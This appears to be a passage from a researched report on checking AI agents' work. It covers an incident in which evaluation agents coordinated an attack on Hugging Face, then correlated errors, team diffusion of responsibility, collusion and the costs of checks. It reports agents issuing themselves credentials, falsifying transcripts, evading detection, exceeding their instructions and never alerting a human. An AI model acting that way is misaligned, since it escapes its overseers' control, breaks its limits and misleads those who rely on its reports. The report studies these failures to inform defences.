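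Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents had a reason of their own to take part and didn't need much persuading.

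### Nobody told a human

Based on Simon and Zurko's argument about accomplices, the attack would be expected to come to light early. It had hundreds of participants, any of whom could have tried to report it, and many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

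Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anybody. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, but told no one. The city clerk in Dixon, by contrast, told the mayor about one unfamiliar bank account.

The agents might have behaved differently if they had had an easy way to report a problem. In experiments by Matter and by Zhong's team, agents cheated less when they had an accepted way to stop work, though neither study tested whether this would lead agents to report one another.

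### How independent the investigation was

The METR and Redwood investigation had some financial, managerial and technical independence, the three kinds in IEEE 1012.

The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

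OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions, supplied the transcripts and could remove confidential information. Some readers objected that agents were already coordinating on the first day of the chosen period, and argued that the investigators should have insisted on the earlier records or refused to publish. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

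There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. This limited their technical independence. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

However, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The investigators also tested whether the final set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one, and they found the likely author of 99. Dixon's auditors never checked Crundwell's records this way. The investigators also published a finding about altered transcripts that is awkward for OpenAI. Their account of what the agents did is probably sound in outline, but it can't establish why the agents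 behaved that way or how well OpenAI handled the incident.

### Unusual conditions and OpenAI's reply

Neither evaluation resembled ordinary use of an AI agent.

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The developers' filters against cyberattacks were off | The filters, production instructions and automated review were absent |
| Difficulty | Some prompts wrongly led agents to think no permitted solution existed | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
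| Main model | Mythos 5, in a configuration that customers can't buy | An unreleased research model trained to be persistent, used by about 95% of the agents involved |
| Internet access | Deliberately open | Supposedly blocked |
| Limits given to agents | No instruction about what they could do online | An instruction to use only the named flaw |

Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of ExploitGym, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the behaviour, though, because in some of AISI's runs agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

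OpenAI replies that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the activity. When it tested agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its products, their tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary tests. It also ran its automated reviewer on transcripts from the incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

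This is plausible. In the tests by Yang and Zhou's team, Codex's automated reviewer worked far better once the request stated its limits, and ExploitGym's instructions stated a limit. Wijk and colleagues also think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't report how much legitimate work the checks would have blocked.

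Detection alone also wouldn't have been enough, because OpenAI's monitoring did detect suspicious activity on 27 June and staff let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What case reports can establish

These reports show that agents can invent a reviewer, issue themselves credentials and falsify a transcript without anyone telling them to, and how it happened. One well-documented case is enough to show this, and to refute a claim that separate instances with different tasks won't cooperate.

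The reports don't show how often this happens. AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about 21 per cent, included an unsanctioned action. But most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents used what earlier ones had left, so the runs weren't independent trials. The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face is an unreliable estimate for the same reason. Wijk and colleagues also studied only agents that had found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

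Agents had already built a message board in May, and in July a different agent started another about five hours before the main one. OpenAI found that agents sometimes learned to use improvised channels during training, where the behaviour could earn a reward. This suggests that these models would use such channels again in similar conditions, but it is weak evidence about models with different training.

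Case reports also cover only what somebody noticed. AISI's agent used a network that attracts attention, and OpenAI's agents overloaded a server. Quieter agents might have gone unnoticed for longer, as a later case suggests. In September 2026, TechSpot reported that OpenAI agents had used a little-known German programming wiki as a message board for about six weeks, sharing answers and ways to avoid detection. Outside researchers discovered this months later and reconstructed about 18,000 posts.

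The reports also can't show how much separation would have helped, because nobody ran the same agents under different arrangements. The closest comparison is OpenAI's removal of the shared credential, after which agents took a week to regain administrator rights by another route. The change may have achieved little, or it might have worked if OpenAI had also been watching for the next attempt.

According to The Decoder, METR has a list of 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and faked results. The list can't show how often agents misbehave without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let outside investigators run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues could neither run the main model in the Hugging Face attack nor study its training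 data. AISI intends to have METR review AISI's own incident and is still working out what the review will cover.

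## Why two instances may not amount to two independent checkers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face began separately and came to cooperate, a dramatic example of how a second instance can stop working as a check. But a reviewer can also let a bad refund change through without planning to help the builder, and the right remedy depends on why it did so.

| Failure | How it could spoil the refund review | Could it happen if the two instances never communicated? |
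|---|---|---|
| Control | The builder writes a narrow brief for the reviewer, or supplies the test results the reviewer relies on | No, because the builder has to reach the reviewer's instructions or evidence |
| Shared error | Both instances read "one refund per purchase" as one per order | Yes |
| Diffusion of responsibility | The builder leaves the full test to the reviewer, and the reviewer assumes the builder ran it | Yes, if each assumes the other exists |
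| Cooperation | The reviewer notices the fault and approves anyway, so that the builder can finish | Sometimes, if the reviewer favours the builder without any request |

The formal rule for gating artifacts deals with most cases of control because it disallows a review that the builder commissioned. But two instances can satisfy the rule and still misread the refund policy in the same way.

### The arithmetic of a second check

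Suppose the builder gets a job wrong with probability p. Count the checker as failing on a job if it would let a faulty version through, and call the probability of that q. A faulty change goes live when both fail on the same job:

P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

r is the correlation between the two failures. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the two tend to fail on the same jobs. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds whatever causes the correlation. If builder and checker each fail on 10 per cent of jobs, the results are as follows.

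| Correlation r | Both fail | Share of the builder's faults that the checker stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In the last row, the checker judges 90 per cent of jobs correctly but catches none of the builder's failures, because it fails on exactly the same jobs. The correlation r can reach 1 only when the two fail equally often. A checker that fails on 5 per cent of jobs can share at most half of this builder's failures, which limits r to about 0.69.

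Some correlation arises because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose neither instance fails on the easier half of the jobs, and each independently fails on 20 per cent of the harder half. Each still fails on 10 per cent of jobs overall, but both fail on 2 per cent instead of 1, and r is about 0.11. The measured correlations in the table are well above that.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Their 27 programmers, students at two American universities, each wrote the decision-making part of a simplified anti-missile system. The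 students had instructions not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 (implied by the study's test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent this, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both.

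About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves the mistakes many people make. They didn't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

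If testing does work that way, a checking agent may be especially likely to miss the faults that remain in code built by a similar agent. A builder that revises its code until the tests pass has already removed the easy ones.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five agent systems running 23 models, which wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

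Using different agent systems helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%). The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

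Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which any two good programs could outvote, and the worst group still failed 419 times. A gate that stops whenever two programs disagree is stricter than a vote, because one correct program is enough to stop a fault, but it still lets through any wrong answer that both programs give.

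### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even after allowing for which company made them. These results are about answering questions, whereas a checker usually judges work instead of redoing it, so evidence about models as judges would be closer to the case of a reviewing agent.

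When Kim and colleagues had one model grade another, the grader tended to mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in nine models that graded written answers without an answer key. Each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

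Those models are now old, but newer studies have similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a vote can't identify which model is right.

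Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost independence. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

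With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. The study counted whatever most of 100 people chose as the correct answer, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

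Using a checker from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 models from five families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with two statistical methods. With the first method, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent within them. With the second, the correlation was also lower across families, but shared acceptance was slightly higher, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

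The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If a builder and a checker each fail on 10 per cent of jobs, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving the checker's failure rate while r stays at 0.36 reduces them to 2.9 per cent. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a weaker one from another family. This fits Sion and April's result that a fresh instance of the builder's model caught more faults than a model from another company.

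The correlations above don't transfer directly to agents with tools, because these studies mostly use short questions. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims, and they suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote. A model reviewing code can also discover its own errors in ways that a model answering an exam question can't, such as by running the program.

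An inexpensive check can reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Using the models' ordinary answers, corrected for a tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30 to 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. The shop could ask its reviewer, in separate runs, whether the policy allows a refund for a second item in the same order and whether it forbids one. But a reviewer that consistently misreads the policy would answer both questions wrongly without contradicting itself.

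### When each leaves the problem to the other

Two capable and well-meaning checkers can also miss a fault because neither looks for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, best known from studies in which bystanders fail to help in an emergency because others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

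In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but they couldn't do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and five points or less for two others.

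On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in a team on another task.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Coders usually kept to their own part of the program, which is sensible for each of them but can leave nobody looking at the whole. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the programs caught under other arrangements than under the ordinary team, averaged over five models. It also shows how much of that gain the three behaviours explain statistically.

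| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 62% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |

The 84 per cent is probably too high. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. Trying to fix the program is also close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

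Srinivasan and colleagues tried having dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager review each coder's work, and a coder couldn't finish a task until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably restored the score to the single agent's level, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either.

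Results were much better when the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy, though on the recommender task it closed only part of the gap for one model.

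This remedy is hard to reconcile with segregation of duties. Sion and April bar verifiers from making repairs, but the safety lead may have succeeded partly because it could make them. An organisation can avoid the conflict by counting the safety lead as a builder and keeping a separate approver. The approver still needs to be responsible for a question about the whole system, such as "can any customer get two refunds for one item?", and to have permission to run the tests that would answer it.

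Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks where the goals conflicted. They treat the single agent's choice as the right one, but the instructions could also be read as allowing an agent to catch fewer sepsis cases at lower cost. Diffusion of responsibility may have less effect where the goals are compatible and the builder has an obvious fault to find.

### The economics of a side deal

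In the team experiments, nobody had a reason to hide a fault. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a case where somebody does. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of something the worker would rather conceal, and the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

Suppose the worker would lose $10,000 if the supervisor reported the proof. The worker would pay the supervisor up to $10,000 not to report it, so the owner has to offer at least that much for reporting, minus the cost of arranging a secret payment. This makes honest supervision expensive, and the owner may end up with less of it.

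Harsher punishment can make this worse. If the worker's loss rises to $50,000, so does the largest bribe the worker would offer. For this reason, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) found in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that the heaviest possible punishment isn't the best policy for a company's shareholders. In their model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The best arrangement can be to rely on the internal auditor and send in an external one at random.

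A supervisor can collude with the agent it supervises without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from an agreement not to look. A reviewing agent that skips the difficult tests can truthfully report that it found no problems, so a gate should record which checks the reviewer ran as well as its verdict.

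### Do the assumptions hold for copies of one model?

These models assume that the supervisor wants something in return for staying silent. But if two copies of an AI model both want the task finished, the one supervising may stay silent without a bribe. The owner then can't prevent collusion by making bribes harder to pay.

Two instances of the same model don't automatically share an aim, because an instance's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. A reviewer told only to find faults may have no goal that depends on the builder finishing. This is a good reason not to give the builder and reviewer the same goal, such as "get the refund fix live today". However, training might give both a general tendency to treat approval as success, which separate instructions may not remove.

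The models also assume that the parties to a side deal have reason to mistrust each other, because either may take the money and break the deal, or confess. Mistrust may restrain agents less, given that none of the agents at Hugging Face told a human about the attack. But an organisation can record every message between its agents and close channels they don't need, which employers can rarely do with people.

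The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the outside auditor never colludes. A third instance that can read the same message board as the other two, or takes instructions from the same coordinator, is closer to Kofman and Lawarree's internal auditor, even if the organisation calls it external. A person, a fixed program, or an instance with no channel to the others fits the assumption better.

Experiments on spontaneous cooperation mostly involve games and markets. In some simulated markets, language models that set prices for competing firms kept prices high without being told to collude. Those agents profited from high prices, however, and a reviewer has no such profit to share. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent, which is a sensible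 way to read such results.

A better test would give reviewers the same faulty changes under different conditions. Approvals by reviewers who had no contact with the builder would mostly reflect shared errors or carelessness. If approvals rose when the two could exchange messages, the cause would be persuasion or cooperation. If approvals rose when the reviewer was told only that a copy of itself had written the code, that would be evidence of favouritism. Without such comparisons, evaluators could mistake a shared error for collusion.

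### Which remedy addresses which failure

The table compares five common remedies, along with the named owner that the team experiments suggest.

| Remedy | Control | Shared error | Diffusion of responsibility | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate context | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Another model | No | A little | No | Unclear |
| Fixed rules instead of a model | Yes, if the builder can't change the rules or their inputs | Only for faults that someone can write a rule for | Yes, within the rules' scope | Yes |
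| Evidence from a source the builder can't write to | For evidence, but not instructions | Partly | No | Partly |
| Random outside audit | Can reveal it | Can reveal it, if the auditor has different blind spots | Can reveal it | Can reveal it, if the auditor can't join in |
| A named owner for the whole result | No | No | Yes | No |

A separate context keeps the builder's reasoning from steering the reviewer, provided the builder doesn't write the reviewer's instructions. It can't remove a misunderstanding that comes from training or from an ambiguous policy. It also doesn't address responsibility. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams all had separate contexts, and each coder knew mainly about its own part of the program. The two instances can also still cooperate if they can leave each other messages in a shared folder.

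Another model is worth trying if it is at least as accurate as the builder's. The shop could test this by giving candidate checkers a set of changes with known faults, including faults the builder made, and comparing the share of the builder's faults that each candidate catches. That share reflects both the candidate's accuracy and how closely its errors correlate with the builder's, while a general benchmark score measures only accuracy.

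Fixed rules run every time and aren't influenced by a wish to help. A program that refuses any release in which a repeated request produces a second payment will apply that rule whatever the builder writes in its comments. But it will miss every fault that its author didn't anticipate. If an instance of the builder's model wrote the rule from the same ambiguous policy, the rule will repeat their shared error in a form that looks more objective.

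Evidence that the builder can't alter is particularly good at exposing false beliefs about the world that both instances share. Both may wrongly believe that the payment service recognises idempotency keys, but the service's record of test payments would show the same refund paid twice. The record can't correct a misreading of the policy, because it shows what the shop paid, not what it should have paid. A reviewer that favours the builder can also ignore the record, so the gate should read it directly to check simple facts.

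Of these remedies, only a random audit can reveal all four failures, but it may be slow. If the shop audits 5 per cent of its approvals, and the auditor recognises every faulty one it examines, the shop would have to approve 45 faulty changes before the chance of finding at least one reached 90 per cent. The shop should therefore audit a larger share of the changes that could move a lot of money.

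Audits also let the shop estimate how independent its checker is of the builder. Suppose tests with known faults show that builder and checker each fail on about 10 per cent of jobs, and audits show that 4 per cent of all jobs go live with a fault. The correlation between their failures is then about (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.33, and the checker is stopping 60 per cent of the builder's faults instead of the 90 per cent it would stop if their failures were independent. The correlation doesn't identify the cause, so the auditor still has to read the faulty cases to find out whether the checker had poor evidence, misread the policy, skipped a test or knew about the fault.

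## What separation costs and when it is worth paying for

The shop audits only 5 per cent of approvals because checking costs money, though it would find more faults if it audited them all. Any arrangement that keeps producers and consumers apart also costs money.

| Cost | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Computation | A fresh instance reads the policy and the code and writes its own tests |
| Delay | Double refunds continue while the finished fix waits for approval |
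| Legitimate work blocked | One wrong test stops a correct fix |
| Human attention | An engineer reads the change instead of doing other work |
| Upkeep | Somebody keeps the reviewer's instructions, the gate's rules and the permissions up to date |

### A break-even rule

A check pays for itself when the loss it prevents, averaged over all the actions it examines, exceeds its cost:

p(m₀ − m₁)L > c + fd

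Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, and L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. A share m₀ of harmful actions gets through without the check, and a share m₁ gets through with it. Checking one action costs c, which should include part of the check's upkeep. The check wrongly blocks a share f of legitimate actions, and each false denial costs d.

In an invented example, two actions in a thousand are harmful (p = 0.002). Other safeguards let 85 per cent of these through, and adding the check cuts that to 10 per cent. The check costs $0.50 per action and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate actions, at $30 each, so its total cost per action is about 0.50 + 0.02 × 30 = $1.10. If a harmful action would lose the shop $20,000, the benefit per action is 0.002 × (0.85 − 0.10) × 20,000 = $30, and the check is well worth paying for. If it would lose $200, the benefit is only $0.30,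 and the shop would do better without the check. The check breaks even when a harmful action would lose the shop about $730.

That threshold moves a good deal when one number changes.

| Change to the example | Cost per action | Loss at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $730 |
| Harmful actions are ten times as common | $1.10 | $73 |
| False denials rise to 11.1 per cent, as in Jing's complete system | $3.83 | $2,600 |
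| A person earning $100 an hour spends ten minutes on each check | $17.27 | $11,500 |

The last row assumes that the person catches as much as the automated check did, which is generous.

The rule uses averages, so a shop that would go bankrupt from a single $2 million loss should pay for more checking than the rule implies. The rule also treats p as fixed, though a check can make harmful actions rarer or more common. Factories in Gujarat polluted less once they faced honest auditors, but a builder may take less care if somebody else will check the work.

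### When the checker shares the builder's mistakes

Shared mistakes raise m₁. Let q again be the checker's overall failure rate and r the correlation between its failures and the builder's. Dividing the earlier formula for joint failures by p gives the share of harmful actions that get through:

m₁ = q + r√(q(1 − q)(1 − p)/p)

For simplicity, this treats the new check and the other safeguards as a single checker with q = 0.10.

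| Correlation r | m₁ | Benefit per action when L is $20,000 | Loss at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $30.00 | $730 |
| 0.02 | 23% | $24.60 | $890 |
| 0.05 | 44% | $16.60 | $1,300 |
| 0.10 | 77% | $3.20 | $6,900 |

Even a correlation of 0.10 removes nearly nine tenths of the benefit here, because harmful actions are so rare. If the checker fails on even a few more of them than chance would produce, it misses a large share of them. At a correlation of about 0.11, as many harmful actions get through with the check as without it.

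The correlations from question-answering studies, such as the 0.39 among Kohli's judges, therefore shouldn't go into this formula. The models in those studies made errors often, whereas with these numbers r can't go above about 0.13. An organisation would do better to measure m₁ directly, by giving its checker harmful actions of the kind its own builder produces.

### Extra computation

Running several agents usually costs more than running one. *Agent Primitives* (2026) found that agents communicating in ordinary text often used two to four times as many tokens as a single agent. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the multi-agent version made 1.70 times as many model calls and cost 2.02 times as much per question, an increase of about one cent. It took only 1.31 times as long because some agents ran at the same time.

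Teams can also save time. *RoboTeam* (2026) compared ways of controlling many robot arms. Three team designs finished the median task 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as a single agent. The team design that used the fewest tokens created helpers only when there was work to share. A fixed hierarchy used 1.9 times as many tokens, and much of the difference came from messages between agents. The hierarchy's agents exchanged 471 messages in the median task, compared with 184 in the design that used the fewest tokens.

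Using several agents doesn't always add overhead. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on a small model answered in 7.9 seconds, while the same model alone took 21.8, because each helper read a short prompt instead of the whole conversation. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, though the teams took longer and the two groups had different tasks. *PACE* (2026) recommends comparing tokens, money, delay and other resources separately rather than combining them into a single score.

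These figures all measure the cost of dividing up work, not of checking it. A team can save by sharing what its members already know, but a verifier that relies on the builder's understanding is no longer independent. It has to read the job afresh, so some of its cost is unavoidable. Even so, at an assumed price of $4 per million tokens, the 126,000 extra tokens used by Sion and April's two-phase verifier would cost only about $0.50.

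### Reviewers' time and the queue

Human labour is the most expensive part of separation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23 per cent and lines of code by 30 per cent. Completed work items did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. They attribute the shortfall to code review, which took longer and in which reviewers sent back more changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, similarly found that AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180 per cent but the number of releases by only 30 per cent.

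Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November 2026 with data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results. After firms adopted agents, approval took 56.1 per cent longer, review work rose by an estimated 43.4 per cent, and coding work fell by 22.7 per cent. Completed items rose by 13.7 per cent, a borderline result. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

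Woodruff concludes that the bottleneck shows the control is working, since bugs did not increase even though developers submitted more code of lower quality. That may be partly right, but changes also waited 59.9 per cent longer for a reviewer, and nobody is checking them while they wait. Woodruff also concedes that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages, which the study did not count.

Reviewers themselves are less sure that they are keeping up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, who spent a median of six to ten hours a week on review. Keeping up had become harder for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent. Asked to compare their reviews with those they did before AI-written code, 47 per cent said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they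 wanted, and 19 per cent said they did so less often. One developer told the interviewers that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9 per cent of the people invited took part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

Handing review to another model hasn't clearly eased developers' review load. Most respondents who used AI for review thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it were slightly more likely than non-users to struggle with the volume, perhaps because the developers with the longest queues had turned to AI first.

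*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public projects merged sooner than people's, though the difference was negligible. But merge speed is a poor measure of the work review takes when nobody reviews the change, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests got no review at all. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

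Separating duties by choosing reviewers at random makes collusion harder, but it could lengthen the queue further because a randomly chosen engineer will often have to learn the code first. According to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8 per cent of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data.

### Small firms and compensating controls

Accounting has a longer record of what controls cost to maintain. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of every American listed company to assess its internal controls, and larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to report on that assessment. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's report rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. A survey cited in the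 report put average internal compliance costs at about $700,000 for companies with a single location and $1.8 million for those with revenue above $10 billion.

These are the costs of financial controls in general, and nobody has separated out the part due to dividing duties. They do show how heavily a fixed cost can fall on small organisations. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1.8 million is less than two cents per $100. Soon after the Act, audit fees alone were $1.14 per $100 of revenue at the smallest listed companies and 13 cents at the largest, according to figures reproduced in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*

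The benefit is harder to see in the figures. Between 2014 and 2016, 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies a year made a material correction to their accounts, compared with 2.7 per cent of the mid-sized companies that had to pay for the auditor's report. The two groups differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the report was useless. But GAO also cites a study of companies that later corrected their accounts, which found that auditors had earlier given 66 per cent of them a clean opinion on their controls, so the report had an m₁ of about two thirds as a warning system.

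When a firm has too few staff to divide the duties, accountants accept compensating controls, which leave the duties combined but limit wrongdoing or make it harder to hide. The owner might open the bank statements personally, approve every new supplier and count the stock without warning. Most such controls work only after the money has gone, whereas GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells managers to prioritise preventing problems.

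Someone who runs a business alone with a coding agent is in the same position. The owner can start any number of reviewers, but they also set the task, so the formal rule would disqualify any reviewer they brief. Somebody building alone, with no other users yet, doesn't face the same problem as a team that maintains an old application (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). A sole owner who does have customers could set a daily refund limit at the payment service, compare the service's own record with the orders each evening, and keep the previous version of the website ready to restore. These measures don't make the review independent, but the refund limit caps L and the evening comparison uses evidence that the agent didn't produce.

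### Checks that people switch off

A check does not protect people who turn it off or work around it. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and Nash and Poland expected office staff to borrow passwords rather than wait for an absent colleague. Companies can also leave a costly regime. Fox News reported in 2006 that, according to RAND researchers, the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley had led more small companies to give up their stock market listing, which freed them from the auditor's report.

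Code review is under similar pressure. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company whose managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. The review load also doubled, and AI review largely replaced human review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47 per cent of whom said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

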